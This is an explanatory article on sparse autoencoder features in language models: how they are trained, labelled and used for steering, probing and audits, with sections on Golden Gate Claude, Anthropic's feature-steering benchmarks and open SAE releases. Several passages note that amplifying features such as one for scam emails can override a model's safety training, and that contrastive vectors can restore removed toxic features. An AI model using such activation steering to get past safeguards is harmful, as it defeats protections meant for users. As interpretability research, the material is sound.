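# Sparse autoencoder features in use: public demos, open releases, commercial products and model audits

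## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it can be used

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few components, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a landmark, a bug in a program or insincere praise. Software can read or change a feature's strength while the model runs. Most early SAEs were built for small models. In May 2024, the AI developer Anthropic published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Since then, companies have used features in public demos, downloadable tools, paid products and safety audits of new models.

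### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are its activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both blocks read from one shared vector per position and add their output back to it. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as follows, leaving out some normalisation steps:

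h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector and h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ. Every block only adds to the stream. Feature steering depends on this, because it uses an outside program to add to the stream too, and the later layers process the sum like any other input.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time rarely works well. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. An observer can learn very little from a high activation on such a neuron.

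The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but far more that are nearly so. If only a few concepts occur in any one piece of text, a network can represent each concept with its own direction, with a little interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built very small networks in which this happens in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They thought superposition was likely to occur in real models too, but were much less sure that the geometry they had found would carry over. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

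Feature directions seem easier to interpret than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared a random sample of features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered neurons. When another model, Claude 3 Opus, tried to explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text, it did significantly better on the features.

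### The equations

Let x be the residual-stream vector at one token. An SAE has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = activation(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix and adds a constant vector, the bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, and the result f(x) has one number per feature. That number, f_i(x), is the activation of feature i. The decoder tries to rebuild x from these numbers. Each column of W_dec, written d_i, is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum:

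x̂ = b_dec + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases over a large collection of activations. It minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and, in most designs, a penalty that grows with the number or size of the active features. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains that, for a given dictionary size and training method, having fewer active features normally makes the reconstruction worse.

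SAEs differ mainly in their activation function. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which directly fixes the number of active features. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature. The choice of function affects how to interpret an activation. ReLU SAEs usually rely on a penalty on activation size, which pushes all activations below their proper level, an effect known as shrinkage. An activation of 5 therefore has no meaning outside the SAE that produced it, and researchers often state activations as multiples of the highest value they saw in a reference dataset.

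Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE on GPT-4 with 16 million features, which OpenAI calls latents. Only 7% of them were dead. But when GPT-4 ran on the reconstruction instead of the real activations, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, so a list of active features leaves out much of what the model uses.

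Transcoders, which are related to SAEs, come up repeatedly in audits. A transcoder has the same two steps as an SAE, but it uses sparse features to predict the output of a component, usually an MLP, from that component's input. It therefore describes what one part of the network does to the network's state, rather than describing the state itself as an SAE does.

### Where labels come from

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature was most active, and look for what they have in common. When there are millions of features, researchers use a language model to name them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a typical pipeline in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The pipeline collects examples from across the range of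 activation strengths and uses Claude to summarise them. It then scores each summary by testing whether the summary is enough to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.

The resulting explanation is a hypothesis about the feature, and it can be wrong in several ways. It may be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly, because the scoring method rewarded coverage much more than precision. Goodfire found that its pipeline did poorly on many of the most influential features, which often activate on punctuation or on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Claude tended to describe the token and miss what the feature stored about the context.

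Testing a feature's label means deliberately looking for cases where it fails. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that activated on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It also activated on the same mistake in C and Scheme, which ruled out a feature specific to Python. It did not activate on a typo in ordinary English, so it was not detecting typos in general. Division by zero and invalid function arguments activated it too. The team labeled it a feature for errors in code, though they suspected that other features cover other kinds of error. Few of the millions of labels in public use have been tested this thoroughly.

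How well a label fits also depends on how strongly the feature activates. The team had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 activating passages matched the proposed label for each of four hand-picked features. Strong activations matched consistently, and weak ones much less so. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The opposite error, in which a feature fails to activate although its concept is present, was harder to measure. One known cause is absorption, which is a serious defect in a detector. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Barez and colleagues add that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, so a feature is best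 regarded as one workable way to divide up the activations. They recommend three causal checks before relying on a label: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the concept, and whether the effect stays confined to that concept.

### Steering

Feature steering means changing a model's output by adding, removing or fixing a feature's direction while the model runs. The most common form is clamping, which holds one feature's activation at a chosen value c. The formula follows from the decoder. Write the true activation vector as the reconstruction plus whatever the SAE missed:

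x = x̂ + ε

In the reconstruction, feature i contributes f_i(x) d_i. Replace that term with c d_i and leave the others alone, and the reconstruction changes by (c − f_i(x)) d_i. Now add the error ε back. The reconstruction and the error together are just x, so the new vector is

x' = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

If a feature's activation at a token is 2 and the clamp value c is 20, the program adds 18 times the feature's direction d_i to the stream. In a toy stream with three numbers, x = (3, 1, 4) and d_i = (0.6, 0.8, 0) give x' = (13.8, 15.4, 4). If the feature is inactive, the same clamp adds 20 times the direction, and if the activation is 25, it subtracts 5 times the direction. Clamping to zero removes the feature. Encoders never output negative activations, but c can be negative, which moves the stream in the opposite direction.

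Adding the reconstruction error ε back ensures that the intervention changes only the feature. Without ε, the model would run on an imperfect copy of its activations, and researchers couldn't tell the feature's effect from the errors introduced by the copy.

Templeton and colleagues applied the clamp at every token. They tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's observed maximum, and usually had to go outside the range the feature reached on its own. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. With the code-error feature clamped at three times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message for a program that had no error. At minus five times the maximum, it was given a program with a bug and produced the output the program would have had without the bug. These results are good evidence that the label describes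 something the model uses, but they are single examples and don't measure side effects on other tasks. Anthropic's public demo Golden Gate Claude, released in May 2024, used the same technique.

The main rival to a steering feature is a contrastive vector, which needs no SAE. A researcher collects prompts that show a concept and matched prompts that do not, averages the activations on each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

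v = mean(x on prompts with the concept) − mean(x on prompts without it)

Steering then adds a multiple of v to the stream. Clamping is similar because most features are inactive at most tokens, so a clamp adds nearly the same vector, c d_i, almost everywhere. In practice, the two methods differ in how the researcher found the direction.

In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues compared steering with features to steering with contrastive vectors on seven concepts. For gender bias and agreement, the contrastive vector steered about as well as the feature. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and methamphetamine production, only the feature gave useful results. But the test favoured features. The team chose cases in which feature steering had already succeeded, built each contrastive vector from only one or two examples of each kind, and judged the outputs by eye. They say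 that contrastive vectors built from more examples may do as well as features or better. Writing the desired behaviour into the prompt is another alternative, and it requires no access to activations.

### Classification

Features can also serve as inputs to a detector, such as one that flags personal data or a harmful request. The standard alternative is an activation probe, a small classifier trained on raw activations x. It usually computes a linear score w·x + b, with the weights w and constant b learned from labelled examples. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier trained on the feature activations f(x).

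A little algebra shows how much room there is for an SAE probe to do better. Apply an activation probe's weights to the reconstruction:

w·x̂ = w·b_dec + f_1(x)(w·d_1) + f_2(x)(w·d_2) + …

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of feature activations plus a constant, the same form as a linear SAE probe. So every linear activation probe has a close counterpart among SAE probes, except for any information it used from the error ε. Because the features are computed from x, they cannot contain information that x lacks. If an SAE probe outperforms an activation probe, the reason must therefore be the form of its inputs. A few relevant features may be easier to learn from when labeled examples are scarce, or may generalize better to new kinds of text. An engineer can also read the labels of the features with the largest weights to see what the detector responds to.

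Gao and colleagues ran an early test on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a one-input classifier to every latent and kept the best one. The best latent generally beat the best single coordinate of the residual stream. That baseline is weak because an activation probe uses all the coordinates together.

A feature has a separate activation at every token, but a detector often has to judge a whole passage, so engineers commonly take each feature's maximum over the passage. TopK makes it hard to compute one feature alone, because whether that feature stays active depends on how strong the others are. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a workaround used in tests on GPT-4o. After training with TopK, the researchers switched to JumpReLU with one shared threshold, set so that 64 latents per token were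 active on average. Each latent could then be computed on its own.

### Inspecting a transcript

An investigator can also run a conversation through the model, list the features active at a particular point, and check their labels for anything unexpected. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and the model replied that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that answer. When the team clamped it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Nobody had to suspect internal conflict in advance, which is the best argument for a dictionary that covers millions of concepts at once. With a probe or a contrastive vector, someone must first choose the concept and collect examples of it. Barez and colleagues likewise consider SAEs suited to open-ended exploration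 and supervised methods such as probes more direct once the target is known.

Model diffing is a form of inspection that compares two versions of a model, such as those from before and after a stage of training, to find which features changed.

Inspection is also the use that most easily leads to over-interpretation. When the same team asked the model simple questions such as "How do you feel?", the active features included one for artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The team warns that this does not imply malicious goals. The model might use such a feature while explaining that its training was meant to make it harmless. An active feature shows that the model is representing a concept, but finding out how the model uses that concept requires further evidence, ideally from an intervention.

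### Deployments and how to judge them

SAE features can be deployed in several ways, each with a very different standard for success. A public demo only has to run for a while and interest people. A released tool, such as a set of trained SAEs that anyone can download, has to be useful to other researchers. A paid product has to keep its customers, and a production system, such as the personal-data detector at the Japanese internet company Rakuten, has to be accurate and cheap to run on real traffic. In a release audit, features serve as evidence and have to support a conclusion about whether a new model is safe to release. The developer reports them in the system card, the document on capabilities and safety tests that it publishes with the model.

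Each of these uses can be judged by whether it works, whether it beats simpler methods, and whether people keep using it. These questions need separate answers. Steering works if the model changes in the intended way without getting worse at other things, and a detector works if it catches what it is meant to catch. Showing that a feature beats simpler methods requires comparing it with a prompt, a contrastive vector or an activation probe that had the same data and was tuned as carefully. Many demonstrations of features include no such comparison. A method that works may still be dropped because it costs too much to maintain or because something easier comes along, while a mediocre one may stay in use because it is already installed.

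Sparse autoencoders are hardest to compare with simpler methods in audits. A team that wants to catch personal data can train both kinds of probe on the same labelled examples and count the errors. Auditors looking for a problem that nobody has described yet have no labelled examples, so a fair test has to compare what they find using features with what they would have found in the same time by reading transcripts and questioning the model.

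## May to October 2024: Golden Gate Claude and Anthropic's own test of feature steering

On May 21, 2024, Templeton and colleagues published their paper on features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, using the exact version that customers had at the time. Two days later, Anthropic let anyone chat for 24 hours with that model with one feature turned up, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In October, Anthropic published benchmark tests of 29 features from the same research, with mixed results.

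### Finding the bridge feature

The three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, decompose the residual stream halfway through the model. The team chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The training data contained no images and none of the human-assistant dialogues that Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude, yet many features still activated on images and in chats.

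Larger SAEs contain more specific features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE has two counterparts in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Whether a concept has its own feature depends mostly on how often it occurs in text. The largest SAE had about 12 million alive features, and a concept had an even chance of having its own if it appeared slightly less often than once in 12 million words or so. Many familiar things are rarer than that. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Someone who wants to steer a model by picking features from a list may therefore not find the one they need.

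The bridge feature has the ID 34M/31164353, which identifies its SAE and its number in that SAE's dictionary. The team usually looked for such features by running a short prompt through the model and seeing which features were most active. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", this feature was the most active. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Any of the five could plausibly have been the bridge feature, and the team could tell them apart only by checking what else activated each one. The feature they chose was also the most active, on average, when the model processed the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in other languages.

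The team then clamped the feature to 10 times the highest activation they had seen in their reference text. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper, Claude normally answers questions about its physical form by saying that it is an AI and has none. With the feature amplified, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

A feature for sycophantic praise, set to 5 times its maximum, made the model flatter a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". At 20 times its maximum, a feature for hatred and slurs made the model alternate between writing racist text and condemning itself for it. When a feature for scam emails was turned up far enough, the model wrote one, which its safety training normally prevents. Anthropic noted that users of its products could not manipulate the model this way. A company that sold access to features would have to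 deal with the ones that weaken the model's safeguards.

### Twenty-four hours in public

Users could open Golden Gate Claude from a small bridge icon on Anthropic's ordinary chat site. According to Anthropic's announcement, it would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would answer a request for a love story with one about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic did not publish the clamp value for the public version, so the factor of 10 applies only to the example in the paper.

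The programmer Simon Willison recorded a longer sample in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). The model's first suggestion for naming a pet pelican was "Golden Gate", and its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels called for a box of baked bricks and a gallon of seawater. Partway through, the cook was to cross above the bridge by hot-air balloon or helicopter. The recipe still had a list of ingredients, numbered steps and correct grammar, but it was useless. The chat carried a notice that users should not expect reasonable responses.

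Other users also noticed that the steered model stayed fluent while its content went badly wrong. A member of a neuroscience laboratory gave sample conversations to a language model, presented them as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia, and asked for a diagnosis. The resulting report, published in UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), listed confabulation and constant returns to the bridge, alongside preserved grammar. The exercise was playful, and the prompt had already said that the patient had dementia, but the listed symptoms fairly describe the pretzel recipe. Sometimes the steered model also commented on its own lapses. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes a conversation about apple pie in which the model broke off with "Whoops, let me start over" and then went straight back to the bridge. Jack Lindsey,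 an Anthropic researcher, wondered whether a model could also detect the internal cause of such a lapse.

The demo is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. The team had labeled the feature by looking at text that activated it. They then turned it on in conversations where it would normally have been inactive, and the subject of the replies changed to match the label. Earlier steering experiments had mostly used much smaller models, whereas this was a production model answering whatever the public typed. Anthropic concluded that features shape what the model does as well as correlating with concepts in the input.

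The demo did not try to meet the much harder standard of controlling a model while keeping it useful. Anthropic called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That is accurate about the mechanism, which alters one direction in the residual stream and leaves the weights alone, but the effect on the replies was far from precise. Anthropic also distinguished the technique from a system prompt (text that the developer attaches to every conversation) telling Claude to pretend to be a bridge, but it did not compare their results. A prompt that asked the model to keep mentioning the bridge would presumably still have produced a usable pretzel recipe.

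Outside Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2024) asked in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* how much of the research was a demonstration, how much showed typical results, and whether any of it was useful in practice. The idea still attracted public interest, and the developer dlouapre later built an Eiffel Tower version of Golden Gate Claude on an open Llama model.

Anthropic took a step towards letting developers steer Claude. In *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*, Albert (2024) told a developer conference in June that a few testers were already using an interface to find and clamp features, and that he hoped to open it more widely. The sign-up form for this Beta Steering API offered a subset of Claude's features for experiments only. Anthropic made applicants agree to keep it out of production systems and customer-facing apps, and not to use it to get around Claude's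 ethical training.

### The October study

In its May summary, Anthropic had named debiasing as a possible use of steering. Esin Durmus and colleagues tested that idea in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They used 29 features from the 34-million-feature SAE, most related to social bias, political views or neutrality. They tested each feature on every evaluation so they could look for side effects as well as the effects they wanted.

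Two of the benchmarks measured general ability: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. For bias, the team used BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), which covers nine kinds of social bias and gives a higher score when a model's answers follow stereotypes more often. They also used multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration from a collection written by language models. For each question, they sampled 10 answers from the model and used them to calculate its accuracy or how often it chose a given option.

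Anthropic's team varied the strength of steering, which they called the steering factor, from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU stayed close to normal between −5 and 5, a range they called the sweet spot, and fell sharply beyond it. The team was surprised that the same range held for all 29 features. Results on PubMedQA were similar.

The October study does not define the unit of its steering factor. It refers to the May paper for details of the method, and that paper gives clamp values as multiples of a feature's maximum activation. If the October study used the same unit, the bridge example at 10 was well outside the range that preserved the model's abilities, which would fit with the model losing track of the question.

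Multiple-choice accuracy is also a lenient test of whether a model still works. In their *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) turned up a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" and asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered six completions, using both "he" and "she". At a factor of 5, still inside the sweet spot, it gave one completion with "she" and a short explanation that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse. A customer would probably notice the change at 5, even though multiple-choice accuracy hardly moved.

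### Effects on and off target

Within the sweet spot, steering several features had roughly the effects their labels suggest. The table gives the changes Anthropic reported when it raised the steering factor from −5 to 5, or from 0 to 5 for "multiple perspectives and balance". The figures appear to be percentage points, because Anthropic describes a drop from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.

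| Feature turned up | What the test measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Overall bias (BBQ) | about −3 |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Age bias | −17 |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Disability bias | −7 |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10 |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13 |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
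| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9 (direction not stated) |

The most encouraging results came from two similar features, "multiple perspectives and balance" and "neutrality and impartiality". Turning up either one tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. The neutrality feature slightly reduced the model's accuracy on BBQ, while "multiple perspectives and balance" left accuracy about the same, so the latter was the best candidate in the study for reducing this model's bias with a single feature.

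The rows for gender bias awareness are more worrying. A developer who saw that label in a menu might well turn the feature up to make the model fairer, and gender bias would rise. Anthropic suggests that the model puts too much emphasis on gender when steered this way. The nurse example supports that explanation, because the steered model used the stereotypical pronoun and also explained the stereotype. The label accurately describes the text that activates the feature, which discusses gender gaps in professions, but it does not show whether turning the feature up makes answers more or less biased.

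The same feature raised age bias even more than gender bias, although it does not necessarily activate in passages about age. On the political questions, the anti-abortion feature moved answers about immigration more than five times as far as the feature about immigrants taking jobs did, although it did not appear to activate on text about immigration. Anthropic calls these off-target effects, and checking where the features activate would not have revealed them.

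### Why the label does not predict the effect

A feature's label describes the text that activates it, but the effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the feature's direction. Anthropic observes that the label and the effect need not match.

The clamping formula suggests one way in which a mismatch could arise. Suppose a later part of the network picks up information about age along some direction r. Clamping feature i changes that signal by

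(c − f_i(x)) (r·d_i)

Because of superposition, directions in the stream are only nearly at right angles, so r·d_i is often small but not zero. If the overlap is 0.02 and a feature's activation never exceeds 5 in normal text, the feature on its own can shift the age signal by at most 0.1, which may be too little to matter. Clamping the feature from 0 to 50, ten times its maximum, shifts the signal by 1. Strong steering can therefore bring out effects that researchers would not see at the feature's natural strength. Anthropic did not test this explanation.

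The way the team applied steering may also have contributed. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they had to push features beyond their natural range because related features normally activate together and they were moving only one. A single feature at an extreme value puts the model in a state that ordinary text would not produce. In the October study, the program steered the user's question as well as the answer, which could have changed how the model interpreted the question. Anthropic suggested steering only the answer, or scaling only features that were already active, but tested neither.

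Some of the spillover probably comes from the model's own associations. In a small comparison in the appendix, the team prompted the model with one of five positions on abortion, from strongly in favor of abortion rights to strongly against. The share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 12.8% to 83.0% depending on the prompt. None of the prompts mentioned immigration, but the share of anti-immigration answers also varied, from 16.3% to 51.45%. People who hold one of these views often hold the other, so a model trained on their writing may well have learned a link between the two that a cleaner dictionary would not remove.

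### What it means for a product

The October results matter more to a potential customer than Golden Gate Claude, which only had to show that turning up a feature has a visible effect. A product has to produce the intended effect without changing anything else. Loss of ability is comparatively easy to manage, since one range of strengths was safe for all 29 features, so an engineer could build that range in as a limit. Off-target effects are harder to manage because they differ for each feature, occur inside that range, and can affect subjects that nobody thought to check.

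Finding them takes a lot of testing. The MMLU experiment covered 29 features at nine strengths, which required separate runs for about 260 versions of the model. A product with thousands of features would require far more, and customers who turned up several at once would create combinations that the seller had never tested. Labeled features are attractive mainly because a user can read a label and know what the control does, and much of that convenience is lost if every control has to be benchmarked first.

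Anthropic considered the sweet spot and the two bias-reducing features promising, but wrote that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone deploying a steered model would need to evaluate it carefully first. The study tested only 29 of the millions of features in one SAE, on one model. The team drew only 10 answers per question, which made the scores noisy, so small changes such as the 3-point drop in overall bias deserve less weight than the large political ones. The team did not try other sizes of SAE, and thought that a larger one might have features with fewer side effects.

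The comparison with prompts was the least developed part of the study, but it may be the most relevant to a buyer. Prompts moved the political answers at least as far as the features did, and Durmus and colleagues found their side effects about as hard to predict. The prompt describing general opposition to abortion produced more anti-abortion answers (83%) than the one describing strong opposition (68%). The team considered these experiments too limited to settle which method is better. In these experiments, feature steering did not give more precise control than prompting, although it takes more work. A prompt takes almost no effort to write, while feature steering requires someone to train an SAE on the model and then edit the model's activations every time it runs.

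## From 2024 on: open releases for Gemma, Llama and other models

Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat or extend the experiments on its features. From 2024, other developers published SAEs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People who use these SAEs can read features and steer with them without first training an SAE themselves.

### The suites of 2024

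OpenAI's early release had limited practical use. With their paper, Gao and colleagues published their code, a website for browsing features, and a full suite of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model far weaker than any current chatbot. The website also shows features from the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, but visitors cannot try them on their own text because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights.

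Google DeepMind built a much larger suite for Gemma 2, its family of open models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP in every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter model and the chat-tuned version of the 9-billion one have SAEs for three layers each. All the SAEs use JumpReLU, and their dictionaries range from about 16,000 features to a million. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately.

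The team covered every layer so that researchers could do circuit analysis, which means tracing how features in early layers give rise to features in later ones. This is impossible with an SAE at a single layer, like the one behind Golden Gate Claude.

Training a suite of this size took a lot of computing power, although each SAE needed fairly little. An SAE with 131,000 features could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older TPU chips. At that speed, a training run of 8 billion tokens takes about a day. But Google trained thousands of SAEs, and it reports using over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3.

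The project also had to store about 20 pebibytes of activations. At one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, each token produces 3,584 four-byte numbers, so 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the language model again to regenerate them, but few university groups could afford either.

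*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), from a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai, is a comparable suite for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a model in Meta's open Llama family. It has 256 SAEs, one for each combination of 32 layers, four SAE types (one of them a transcoder) and two dictionary sizes (32,000 and 128,000 features). The group trained the SAEs with TopK and switched to JumpReLU afterwards. Their training text, SlimPajama, is public, whereas Google used its own.

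He and his colleagues hoped that shared SAEs would become a "common language" for researchers. Separately trained SAEs often learn different features, so two teams that each train their own may be unable to compare results. If both teams download the same SAE, a feature number refers to the same direction for both.

### Goodfire's SAEs and the size of a file

In January 2025, Goodfire released two of the SAEs used in its commercial steering service, Ember. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes one for layer 19 of the 8B model, with an average of 91 active features per token, and one for layer 50 of the 70B model, with an average of 121. Goodfire trained them on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. To test steering, it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate responses from 0 to 10 on how well they showed a trait, such as talking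 like a pirate, while still addressing the task. The announcement does not include the scores.

The SAE for the larger model comes as a single file, which Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* page lists at 4.3 GB. The model card does not state the dictionary size, but a user can work it out. The residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers per token. Each feature needs 8,192 numbers in the encoder and another 8,192 in the decoder, at four bytes each:

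2 × 8,192 × 4 = 65,536 bytes per feature

Dividing 4.3 billion bytes by this gives about 65,600 features. Dictionary sizes are usually powers of two, and the nearest, 65,536, would take up 4.29 GB. The biases add only about 0.3 MB.

Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 GB at the common precision of two bytes per parameter. The SAE adds only about 3% to that, so a user's main expense is hardware that can run the language model.

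Goodfire removed toxic features before the release and invited safety researchers to request them. This makes it harder to amplify a harmful feature, a risk Anthropic's scam-email example had already shown, but it also removes features useful for detecting toxicity. A determined user could still compute a contrastive vector for toxic text, since the model's activations are fully open.

### Gemma Scope 2

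In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a second suite. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 features at each of the same three points in every layer. It also includes more SAE sizes at four depths in each model, with up to a million features in the residual stream.

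Google changed the way it trained the SAEs. In the first suite, each active feature added a fixed penalty to the training loss, and engineers had to find by trial the penalty that left the right number active. The second suite penalises the distance from a chosen target:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2/L*) (L − L*)²

Here L is the number of active features, L* is the target for that number and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another penalty discourages features that activate very often, which tend to be slightly harder to interpret. A strong version of this penalty eliminated every feature that activated more than 10% of the time.

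The team also used Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls. It divides the dictionary into nested parts, each containing the previous one, up to the whole dictionary. Each part is trained to reconstruct the activations on its own. General concepts tend to end up in the first part, because it has to work without the more specific features outside it. This should reduce absorption, in which a specific feature keeps a general one from activating.

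For circuit analysis, the suite includes transcoders for every layer, with and without a skip connection. A skip connection is an extra matrix that carries the input directly to the output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The skip matrix handles the part of the MLP's work that is a simple linear map, leaving the features to describe the rest. If researchers hold attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of transcoder feature i on the input to a later feature j is a simple product:

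f_i(x) (w_j · d_i)

In this product, w_j is the row of weights that feature j applies to the stream. Researchers can therefore add up the direct contributions to a feature one by one, which would be much harder through the original, nonlinear MLPs.

Some concepts are spread over several layers, and separate SAEs may learn duplicate features for them. Google addressed this with crosscoders, which use one dictionary for four layers. Each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones. Google also trained cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. Each of their features contributes to the MLP outputs of several layers. In tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, these transcoders needed fewer features than ordinary ones to account for the same share of a prediction. But their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, which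 is probably why Google did not train them for the larger models.

Every SAE in the suite also has a version for the chat-tuned model. The team took the SAE for the base model and continued training it on conversations made up of user prompts from two public collections and responses generated by Gemma. The features mostly carry over, so researchers can compare a feature before and after chat training. These versions are useful for safety research because refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) mainly concern chat models.

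### Releases in 2026

Alibaba's Qwen team released an open suite of SAEs for its own models on 30 April 2026, according to Qwen (2026). The team's technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), lists 14 groups of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Six of the models are base versions, and two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The SAEs cover the residual stream at every layer and use TopK with 50 or 100 active features.

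Qwen presents the suite as a set of development tools. In one case study, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the active features, found a strong one for Chinese text, and suppressed it. The response then stayed in English. In another case study, turning up a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. These are single examples, and the team does not compare them with asking for English or a classical style in the prompt.

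Other proposed uses are in testing and training models. The features that a benchmark activates roughly indicate which skills it tests, so a developer could use them to look for redundant questions without running many models on the benchmark. During fine-tuning, the Qwen team added a penalty on language-specific features to reduce unwanted switches of language. For reinforcement learning, the team steered repetition-related features to generate examples of endless repetition, which are otherwise rare, and trained the model to avoid it. Neither method needs the SAE after training, so the deployed model avoids the extra computation that steering would require.

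Independent groups soon filled some of the gaps. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of the chat versions of Qwen3. The training text is public, which makes the SAEs easier to reproduce. The table compares the main suites released after OpenAI's.

| Release | Models | Layers | Features per SAE | Training text |
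|---|---|---|---|---|
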